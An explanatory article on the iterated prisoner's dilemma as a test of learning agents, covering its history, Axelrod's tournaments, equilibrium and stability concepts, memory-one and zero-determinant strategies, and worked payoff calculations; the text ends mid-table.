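# The Prisoner's Dilemma as a Test of Learning Agents: Which Outcomes Are Stable and Which Are Reached

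## The game and the three questions asked of learning agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting pays a player more whatever the other does, yet both players earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Since the 1950s, economists, biologists, political scientists and philosophers have used the game as a model of the conflict between private and common advantage. Researchers also use it to study how learning agents affect one another. These agents are programs, people or animals that change their behaviour in response to the payoffs they receive.

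The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Silence counts as cooperation because it helps the other suspect, and confession counts as defection.

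### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Game theorists replace the prison sentences with four payoffs, where higher is better: T (the temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The conventional values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

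| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R = 3, 3 | S, T = 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | T, S = 5, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

Any four payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Studies of repeated play usually also require that 2R > T + S, as *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) does in its definition. This condition ensures that two players earn less by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates, which averages (T + S)/2 each per round, than by always cooperating. With the conventional payoffs, taking turns averages 2.5 and steady cooperation earns 3. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, more than steady cooperation.

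If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is better in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperation. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see this and need not guess at the other's reasoning. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Economists call such an outcome inefficient because a different one would make both players better off.

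A *strategy* is a complete rule for choosing moves, and a *strategy profile* lists one strategy for each player. A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player gains by changing strategy alone. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by switching to defection. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains 1 by switching. From mutual defection, a player who switches loses 1, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it because the definition covers only changes by one player at a time.

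Many papers use a special case called the donation game. Cooperating means giving up c so that the other player gains b, with b larger than c, and defecting means doing nothing. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) sets b = 1 and c = 1/2, which gives 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. In the donation game, defecting gains exactly c whatever the other player does, which is not true of the general game. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and no choice of b and c can reproduce that difference. Results proved for the donation game therefore need checking before they are applied to the conventional payoffs.

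### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. They doubted that real players would settle on a Nash equilibrium. To test this, they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a game with this payoff structure one hundred times in a row, and the two men often cooperated. Flood published the work in a RAND report in 1952. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reported six experiments on how well existing theory fitted the way people actually played or bargained.

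John Nash, whose equilibrium was under test, commented on a draft, and Flood printed his comments as a footnote. Nash objected that one hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, so the result did not show that defecting in a single round is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Nash's ten-sentence footnote already distinguished games with a known last round from games that may always continue. He also described what theorists now call grim trigger (cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever) and identified it as an equilibrium of the second kind of game.

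Albert Tucker, a mathematician at Princeton, made up the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) traced the story, through a letter from Tucker, to an unpublished handout of May 1950 titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". The earliest printed use of the game's present name that historians of the game have found is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though writers often credit Tucker with the name as well.

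Attention to the Prisoner's Dilemma grew slowly at first and then very fast. Game theorists count 78 distinct games for two players with two moves each when only the order of the payoffs matters. Guerra-Pujol (2013) observes in *The Parable of the Prisoners* that the Prisoner's Dilemma has drawn the most interest of these.

### Playing it again

In a *repeated game*, the same two players meet round after round and remember what happened. A strategy is now a rule that turns the history of play into a next move. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, while ALLD always defects. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. In a two-round game, a player chooses a first move and a response to each of the four possible first-round outcomes, which makes 32 strategies. With three rounds there are more than two million.

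The strategy that theory recommends depends on how the game ends. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly one hundred rounds. In round one hundred nobody can retaliate later, so both defect. In round ninety-nine both foresee this and know that their choices cannot change it, so they defect there too. The same reasoning extends back to the first round. It also holds if the players share knowledge of any upper limit on the length, however distant. But the argument is fragile, because it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small suspicion that the other player might be following tit-for-tat is enough to support cooperation until close to the end. In experiments, people do cooperate for most of a long game of fixed length.

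Most modern work avoids a known last round by using a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1. It is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this one's or, equivalently, the chance that there is a next round. A player who earns x in every round gets a total of x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 30 and permanent mutual defection 10.

When the game is repeated, the prospect of later losses can deter defection. A player who defects on a cooperating partner gets 5 instead of 3, an immediate gain of 2. If the partner then defects forever, the player gets at most 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, those losses have a present value of 18, so defecting leaves the player worse off. At δ = 0.1 their present value is only about 0.2, and the incentives are nearly the same as in the one-round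 game.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, made the repeated game a common testbed around 1980. He asked fourteen scientists who had written on the game to submit computer programs, added a program that moved at random, and had every program play 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a pair that always cooperated scored 600 each and a pair that always defected scored 200 each. He ranked the programs by total points. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the results as a "primer" on playing the game well.

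Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match. The eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. Axelrod then published his analysis and invited new entries for a second tournament, with a random stopping point to prevent end-of-game tricks. Tit-for-tat won again, out of 63 programs. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and its behaviour is easy for others to understand.

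Tit-for-tat's win in the first tournament depended on the format. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reused the tournament's scores but divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11.0% of the tournaments, and the program that had originally come second won 30.0%. When they counted matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat came last, because a program that only copies defections can never outscore its opponent. The eight programs that never defected first won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments. The evidence for not defecting first is therefore much stronger than the evidence for tit-for-tat in particular, though it comes from one field of entrants and one payoff table.

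The results of the original second tournament can be checked because code for all 63 entries survives. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) is the first systematic attempt to reproduce the results by running the old Fortran programs rather than rewriting them.

No program can be best against every set of opponents. Always defecting is best against opponents that all ignore history, but always cooperating does better against opponents that all start by cooperating and never forgive a defection. A tournament therefore measures performance against the programs entered in it, which stay the same throughout. A learning agent's opponents, however, change while it learns.

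### Why a benchmark, and the complaint against it

Part of the game's appeal is its simplicity. Four payoffs specify it completely, and the single-round game has only one equilibrium, so a researcher can easily check whether a learner has reached it. The repeated game has so many equilibria that equilibrium analysis cannot predict which one a population will reach. By the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, nearly any average payoff that leaves each player no worse off than they could guarantee alone can be sustained in equilibrium. Wolfe and Plotkin call the repeated game a "natural testbed" because its large strategy space is hard for any learning rule.

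Switching from cooperation to defection also raises a player's own payoff but lowers the combined payoff. Against a cooperator, the player who switches gains 2 and the other loses 3. Against a defector, the player who switches gains 1 and the other loses 4. A learning rule can therefore work as its designer intended, raising its player's payoff at every step, and still leave both players worse off.

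Standard methods for a single learner assume that the environment follows fixed rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their strategies are fixed but wrong when they are learning too. The smallest setting where this error appears has two players with two moves each.

One objection to the Prisoner's Dilemma is that such a small game reveals little about real interactions, which usually involve more people, more options, some talk, and payoffs that nobody has written down. Even a small rule change can matter. Suppose players can also choose to "stay out", which gives both players 2 whenever either one picks it. A player facing a defector then prefers staying out (2) to defecting back (1), so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Some game theorists, including Ken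 Binmore and Robert Sugden, argue that it is a mistake to look for a cooperative solution to the one-round game, because it has none. One proposed replacement is the stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation pays more than defecting on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Zheng and colleagues also describe persistent gaps between evolutionary models and experiments with people. They report that imitating others, the usual assumption in those models, accounts for about 62% of people's strategic choices.

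Defenders of the benchmark reasonably reply that if nobody can explain why a learning rule ends up where it does with two players, two moves and four known payoffs, nobody has grounds for predicting what it will do in a market or among a thousand agents. But this argument is stronger for failures than for successes. A rule that learns to cooperate here may do so because of the payoffs, because there is no exit, or because it faced only one opponent, and only further tests can distinguish these causes.

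### Existence, stability and arrival

A small example shows the difference between three questions about a repeated game that are easy to confuse. In this example, δ is 0.9 and the players choose only between tit-for-tat and ALLD. The table shows the row strategy's total payoff.

| | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 |
| **ALLD** | 14 | 10 |

**Does a cooperative equilibrium exist?** It does here, because a player who meets tit-for-tat earns 30 by also playing tit-for-tat and only 14 by always defecting. ALLD against ALLD is also an equilibrium, since switching to tit-for-tat would lower a player's payoff from 10 to 9. The table has the structure of a stag hunt. This partly supports the critics who prefer that game, since repetition turns the dilemma into a stag hunt when δ is high enough.

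**Is the outcome stable?** An outcome is stable if a population already there stays there when a few members start doing something else. Equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by switching alone, and some switches leave a player's payoff unchanged. In a population of tit-for-tat players, for example, someone who always cooperates also earns 30, so payoffs do not stop such players from becoming common. If they do, a defector who earns 50 from each of them can do very well.

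Whether the agents reach the cooperative equilibrium depends on where they start and how they learn. In a population where almost everyone always defects, a lone tit-for-tat player earns about 9 while the others earn 10. Both imitation and natural selection (which theorists often model with the replicator dynamics) will therefore remove it, even though the cooperative equilibrium exists. Agents that adjust their own strategies by trial and error need a separate analysis, and Wolfe and Plotkin cite several studies in which such agents frequently ended in defection.

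## How to compute the expected payoffs of mixed strategies

The totals of 30, 9, 14 and 10 in the last table came from following two deterministic strategies round by round. Strategies that involve chance require averages instead. The average takes one line to calculate for a single round, but in the repeated game each player's next move depends on the last outcome, so we have to track how one outcome leads to the next.

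### One round

A player with a mixed strategy chooses each action with a fixed probability. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. Neither sees the other's move before choosing, so the probability of each joint outcome is the product of the probabilities of the two players' actions. In the table, CD means that the first player cooperated and the second defected.

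| Outcome | Probability | First player's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 3 | 0.54 |
| CD | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 5 | 0.60 |
| DD | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |

The products add up to 1.42, the first player's expected payoff. The second player gets 5 in CD and 0 in DC, so its expected payoff is 2.92.

Now let the first player cooperate with probability p and the second with probability q. The first player expects 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to

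1 − p + 4q − pq.

The slope of this expression in p is −(1 + q), which is negative for every q, so cooperating less always raises a player's expected payoff and the best choice of p is 0. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability 0.3, always defecting gives an expected payoff of 2.2. The slope in q is 4 − p, which is always positive, so each player gains when the other cooperates more.

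For fixed q the expected payoff is a straight line in p. A mixture therefore never beats the better of the two pure moves, though it can tie with it in games where the slope is zero. For any four payoffs, the formula is

P + (S − P)p + (T − P)q + (R − S − T + P)pq.

The coefficient of pq is −1 with the conventional payoffs and 0 in the donation game, and this difference matters again in the repeated game.

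### The matrix form for populations

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes a one-shot game by its payoff matrix and an agent's policy by a probability distribution over its actions. If A is the first player's payoff matrix and x and y are the two players' strategies, the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy. For example, suppose A has rows (3, 0) and (5, 1), x = (0.6, 0.4) and y = (0.3, 0.7), with the probability of cooperating listed first. Then Ay = (0.9, 2.2), which gives the first player's expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting. Weighting these by x gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 1.42.

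The vector y can also describe a population in which 30% of players always cooperate and 70% always defect. Against random members of this population, a cooperator averages 0.9 and a defector averages 2.2. The rows and columns of A can also be strategies for the repeated game. If the entries are the four totals for tit-for-tat and ALLD at δ = 0.9, and the population is split evenly between the two strategies, tit-for-tat players average 19.5 and defectors average 12.

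Small populations need a correction because nobody plays against themselves. In a group of ten with five cooperators, each cooperator meets four cooperators and five defectors and averages 12/9, or about 1.33. Each defector meets five cooperators and four defectors and averages 29/9, or about 3.22. In a large population with the same mix, the averages would be 1.5 and 3. For the donation game, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that a cooperator in a group of N players earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector, however many cooperators there are. The second term arises because cooperators can't receive their own help, and it vanishes as N grows.

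### From one outcome to the next

A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each player lists their own move first, so "after CD" means after the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
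| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | g | 1 | g |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here g is the probability of forgiving a defection. Considering only such short memories is less limiting than it may seem. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a memory-one player's long-run score against an opponent with a longer memory is exactly the score it would get against some memory-one opponent. That memory-one opponent depends on both players' strategies, so the theorem covers scores within one match and does not show that longer memory is useless in a population.

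The first player's four cooperation probabilities are p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, and the second player's are q_CC, q_CD, q_DC and q_DD. Given the last outcome, the two players choose independently, so the one-round rule of multiplying probabilities applies to each row of a four-by-four *transition matrix*, M. Each row uses two cooperation probabilities, one for each player. The outcomes in M are written from the first player's point of view.

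| Last round | First player cooperates next with probability | Second player cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC | q_CC |
| CD | p_CD | q_DC |
| DC | p_DC | q_CD |
| DD | p_DD | q_DD |

If the two players cooperate with probabilities m and n, the chances that the next round ends in CC, CD, DC and DD are mn, m(1 − n), (1 − m)n and (1 − m)(1 − n). Those four numbers are the row of M.

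Programs most often go wrong in the second and third rows. An outcome that is CD for the first player is DC for the second, so p_CD goes with q_DC.

If v lists the probabilities of the four outcomes in one round, then vM lists them for the next. A *stationary distribution* is a v that satisfies vM = v and has entries that add up to 1. It gives the long-run share of rounds that end in each outcome. The first player's long-run average payoff is 3v_CC + 5v_DC + v_DD, and the second player's is 3v_CC + 5v_CD + v_DD.

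The stationary distribution is unique when every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, as Nowak (2026) notes in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*. With deterministic strategies, it can fail to be unique. For example, two error-free tit-for-tat players each earn 3 a round if both open with cooperation, 1 if both open with defection, and an average of 2.5 if only one opens with defection, because they then take turns defecting. The long-run average still exists for any pair of memory-one strategies, but Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) point out in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that it may depend on the opening moves. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), a small chance of error in each move removes that dependence.

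Errors can also change the expected payoffs a great deal. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the opposite of their intended move with probability 0.01. Each player's four cooperation probabilities become 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01, and the transition matrix is as follows.

| Last round | Next CC | Next CD | Next DC | Next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
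| CD | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| DC | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| DD | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The columns add up to 1 as well as the rows, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next, and the stationary distribution gives each of them a quarter. Both players average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, which is what two players tossing fair coins would earn, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also observes. The columns add up to 1 for any error rate, so making errors rarer lengthens the spells of each outcome but does not raise the long-run average. At an error rate of 0.01, spells of mutual cooperation and mutual defection each last about fifty rounds.

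Two win-stay, lose-shift players with the same error rate do much better. After a single mistaken defection, both intend to defect, and after that mutual defection, both intend to cooperate again. In the stationary distribution, both cooperate in about 96% of rounds, and each player averages about 2.95 per round.

### Discounted payoffs

With a discount factor below 1, early rounds count for more, and the first move never drops out of the calculation. The opening probabilities p₀ and q₀ give the distribution of the first round's outcome, v₀ = (p₀q₀, p₀(1 − q₀), (1 − p₀)q₀, (1 − p₀)(1 − q₀)). After t further rounds the distribution is v₀Mᵗ. Weighting each round by δᵗ and adding up a geometric series of matrices gives the average discounted payoff

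(1 − δ) v₀ (I − δM)⁻¹ · (R, S, T, P),

where I is the identity matrix. Both McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, and LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, use this formula. The factor 1 − δ turns a total into an average per round. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) describes the same step as dividing by the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 the expected number is ten, so the averages are one tenth of the totals in the earlier table.

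The part of the formula before the payoffs is a list of discounted frequencies, w, and it satisfies

w = (1 − δ)v₀ + δwM.

This version is easier to solve by hand, and it shows how the two kinds of average are related. As δ approaches 1, the first term goes to zero and the equation becomes vM = v. When tit-for-tat plays ALLD at δ = 0.9, the first round is CD and every later round is DD, so w gives CD a weight of 0.1 and DD 0.9. Tit-for-tat averages 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and ALLD averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, which are the totals of 9 and 14 multiplied by 1 − δ.

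Researchers who train learning agents often use this quantity as their score. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure each memory-one policy in the prisoner's dilemma by its exact discounted value, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This removes the luck of individual matches from the measurement, although the agents still learn from sampled play.

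### Reactive strategies

A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move, so apart from the first move, two numbers describe it: the probability a of cooperating after the other cooperated, and the probability f of cooperating after the other defected. Wolfe and Plotkin call the difference r = a − f the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for any player who ignores the other's moves.

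Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which each player cooperates. The first player cooperates with probability f₁ after a defection and with r₁ more after a cooperation, so x₁ = f₁ + r₁x₂. In the same way, x₂ = f₂ + r₂x₁. Solving the two equations gives

x₁ = (f₁ + r₁f₂)/(1 − r₁r₂) and x₂ = (f₂ + r₂f₁)/(1 − r₁r₂).

In the donation game the first player's long-run payoff is then bx₂ − cx₁. Written out in full, it is

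[b(f₂ + r₂f₁) − c(f₁ + r₁f₂)]/(1 − r₁r₂).

Suppose b = 1 and c = 0.5, and a player with a = 0.9 and f = 0.3 meets one with a = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Both degrees of reciprocity are 0.6, so the denominator is 0.64. The first player cooperates in 0.42/0.64, or about 0.656, of rounds, and the second in 0.38/0.64, or about 0.594. The first earns 0.594 − 0.328, or about 0.266 a round, and the second earns about 0.359. The more cooperative player earns less than its partner, but both earn more than the zero they would get from mutual defection.

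Only the two cooperation rates matter here because the donation game satisfies R + P = T + S, a property that *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* calls equal gains from switching. Lesigang and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in such games, replacing any opponent of a reactive player with one who plays each action at the same overall rate but ignores history changes neither player's long-run payoff. In the example, a player who cooperates at random in 65.6% of rounds would also earn 0.266 against the second strategy. The formula is smooth in all four probabilities, which makes it convenient for studying learners that follow payoff gradients.

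With the conventional payoffs, the first player's long-run average in any repeated match is 1 − x₁ + 4x₂ − v_CC, where x₁ and x₂ are the players' long-run cooperation rates and v_CC is the frequency of mutual cooperation. For two reactive players with a unique stationary distribution, v_CC equals x₁x₂, because each player's move depends only on the other's previous move and the two moves in any round are independent in the long run. The one-round formula therefore still works with x₁ and x₂ in place of p and q. The same pair of strategies earns about 2.33 and 2.64 at the conventional payoffs. The one-round formula does not work for memory-one strategies in general. Two win-stay, lose-shift players with a 1% error rate each cooperate in about 97.1% of rounds. If their moves were independent, they would both cooperate in 94.2% of rounds, but they actually do so in 96.1%.

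### How one player can fix a relation between the two payoffs

Press and Dyson found that a memory-one player can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. The result surprised researchers because the game was decades old and its mathematics is elementary.

*Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) follows a short route to the result. Call the players X and Y. X's probability of having cooperated in a given round is the sum of that round's probabilities of CC and CD. Her probability of cooperating in the next round is the average of her four strategy numbers, weighted by the same outcome probabilities. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in her cooperation probability between the two rounds. Over many rounds these changes add up to the last probability minus the first, which can never exceed 1 in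 size. The average change per round therefore shrinks to zero, and the long-run frequencies must satisfy

(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0.

Theorists know this as Akin's lemma. Y's strategy affects the four frequencies, but X alone chooses the four coefficients. Suppose she picks numbers α, β and γ and sets each coefficient equal to α times her own payoff in that outcome, plus β times Y's payoff, plus γ. The equation then becomes

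αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0,

where s_X and s_Y are the long-run average scores. Press and Dyson reached the same equation by writing the scores as ratios of determinants. In the numerator, one column contains only X's four coefficients. When X makes that column match the column of payoffs, the determinant is zero, which is why theorists speak of *zero-determinant strategies*. X's choice is limited only because her four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

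When α = 0, X alone determines Y's average score. For example, the cooperation probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 hold it to exactly 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates a quarter of the time and Y gets 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates two thirds of the time and Y gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. X can force Y's score to any value between P and R, but she cannot fix her own score, because the only strategy that satisfies the equations for doing so always repeats its own first move.

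An *extortionate* strategy makes X's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple of Y's surplus. For a multiple of 3, the relation is s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1). To build the strategy, X takes her own payoff minus 1 in each outcome, subtracts three times the same quantity for Y, and divides the result by a number large enough to keep the probabilities valid. Any divisor of 13 or more works, and Press and Dyson use 26.

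| Outcome | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | Difference, with Y's tripled | Divided by 26 | X's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 ≈ 0.85 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 ≈ 0.27 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficients in the first two rows are p_CC − 1 and p_CD − 1, so the last column adds 1 to them to give p_CC and p_CD. Calculations with the transition matrix confirm the relation against three simple opponents.

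| Y's strategy | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

X's surplus is three times Y's in every row. Y's best reply is to cooperate fully, which gives X more than the 3 she would earn from mutual cooperation. But X controls only the ratio of the surpluses, so a Y who is willing to sacrifice his own payoff can hold both players to 1. Two such extortioners also hold each other to 1. "Dominate" in their paper's title therefore means outscoring the opponent in a match, not necessarily earning a high score. Whether an extortioner profits depends on whether its opponent learns to cooperate, which research on learners that take account of each other examines.

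Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family. Setting the multiple to 1 and the divisor to 5 gives the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the relation becomes s_X = s_Y.

Discounting makes these strategies harder to construct. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) notes that X's opening move now enters the relation. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derived the minimum discount factor for each main type. They also proved that the only strategies that enforce a linear relation are the zero-determinant ones and those that cooperate with a fixed probability in every round. To enforce the multiple of 3 at the conventional payoffs, X must open with defection, and δ must be at least 9/13, or about 0.69. Below that threshold, future rounds carry too little weight for her to enforce the relation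 with valid probabilities.

### Usual errors

The first move is the easiest to leave out, since many papers give a memory-one strategy as only four numbers. Leaving it out does no harm when every move is subject to error and there is no discounting. Otherwise, the first move can change the result. The three earlier error-free tit-for-tat matches, for example, had the same four numbers but average payoffs of 3, 2.5 and 1.

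Long-run averages mislead when the discount factor δ is low. Against tit-for-tat, ALLD has a long-run average of 1, compared with 3 for cooperating, but at δ = 0.1 its discounted average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Even a high δ may be too low to approximate the infinite game. McAvoy and colleagues use δ = 0.999 for this purpose, which ensures that the payoffs exist. But if two tit-for-tat players open with cooperation and err once in 10,000 moves, the noise level in many of Nowak's simulations, they average about 2.90 at that δ and 2.25 in the infinite game. The averages differ because a match of a thousand rounds contains an error only about one time in five. The approximation works only if the expected match length is much greater than the typical wait for an error.

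Payoff scales also differ between papers. Nowak sets R = 1 and P = 0, which turns the conventional payoffs into T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. An average of 2.25 on the conventional scale then becomes 0.625. This rescaling doesn't change how any two strategies compare.

A subtler mistake is to mix over whole strategies in a model where players mix over moves. Garrido-Merchán uses the term behavioural strategy for a rule that has a separate distribution for each situation a player can face, and distinguishes it from a single lottery over complete plans. The two are equivalent in one round, but they can give different payoffs in the repeated game. Suppose one player tosses a coin every round, and another tosses it once and then plays either ALLC or ALLD for the whole match. Against tit-for-tat, the first has a long-run average of 2.25, while the second expects 2, the average of 3 from ALLC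 and 1 from ALLD. Against grim trigger, the second still expects 2, but the first has a long-run average of 0.5 because it soon defects and never regains the other player's cooperation.

The donation game can hide this mistake. Against a reactive opponent, both ways of mixing give the same long-run payoff in that game, because the payoff is linear in the player's cooperation rate. A program that passes its tests on the donation game may therefore give wrong answers with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The single lottery can be written as a memory-one strategy that cooperates first with probability 0.5 and then always repeats its own last move. Its four cooperation probabilities after the first move are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the first move determines all the later ones.

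## How to test whether a strategy is stable

Stability tests compare expected payoffs, where V(s, t) is the payoff a player of strategy s expects against a player of strategy t. The standard test comes from biology. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) trace it to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who wanted to explain why animals of the same species rarely injure each other seriously when they fight.

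### The two conditions

Suppose that almost everyone in a large population plays s, a small share ε plays a mutant strategy t, and players meet at random. A native expects (1 − ε)V(s, s) + εV(s, t), and a mutant expects (1 − ε)V(t, s) + εV(t, t). The strategy s is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if natives expect strictly more than mutants whenever ε is small enough, whatever t is. Because ε is small, payoffs against natives settle the comparison unless they tie. Maynard Smith and Price therefore required that, for every other strategy t, one of two conditions holds:

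- V(s, s) > V(t, s): the mutant does worse against natives than natives do.
- V(s, s) = V(t, s) and V(s, t) > V(t, t): the mutant ties against natives but does worse than a native does against mutants.

Replacing the last > with ≥ gives the definition of a neutrally stable strategy. The condition V(s, s) ≥ V(t, s) alone defines a Nash equilibrium in which both players use s.

Defection is stable in the one-round game. Against a defector, a mutant who cooperates with probability p > 0 earns an average of 1 − p, which is less than the 1 that defectors earn against each other. If a share ε of the population cooperates, defectors average 1 + 4ε and cooperators average 3ε, so defectors do better even when mutants are common.

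In the repeated game, the list of possible mutants is endless.

### Which discount factors deter defection

Theorists reduce the number of replies they must check by describing strategies as *finite automata*, or machines. A machine has a set of internal states, each with a move attached, and rules for choosing the next state based on the opponent's last move. Grim trigger has two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Against any machine, at least one best reply makes the same move whenever the machine is in a given state, so very few replies need comparing when the machine has two states. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) bases its proofs on this result about best replies.

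Against grim trigger, a player can cooperate forever or defect at some point, and once it defects, its best choice is to keep defecting. Cooperating forever earns 3/(1 − δ), while defecting from the start earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2.

Against tit-for-tat, a player has a third option besides always cooperating and always defecting, because tit-for-tat cooperates again after its opponent cooperates once. The player can defect, cooperate during one round of punishment, and then defect again. Repeating this earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much only when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Deterring permanent defection requires only δ ≥ 1/2, so a test with ALLD as the only mutant gives too low a threshold. At δ = 0.6, for example, cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 7.5 and always defecting earns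 6.5, but alternating earns about 7.8.

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for a single round. When a cooperating partner defects, win-stay, lose-shift receives S and switches to defection. If the partner defects again, it receives P and switches back to cooperation. A permanent defector's payoffs therefore alternate between 5 and 1, starting with 5, and average exactly 3. Since the 5 comes first, any discounting makes defection better than cooperation. At δ = 0.9, the defector's total is about 31.05, against 30 for cooperating. Without errors, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium at the conventional payoffs only at δ = 1, where the future counts as much as the present.

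| Strategy | Most tempting deviation | Minimum δ | At 5, 3, 1, 0 | At 4, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Defect for ever | (T − R)/(T − P) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
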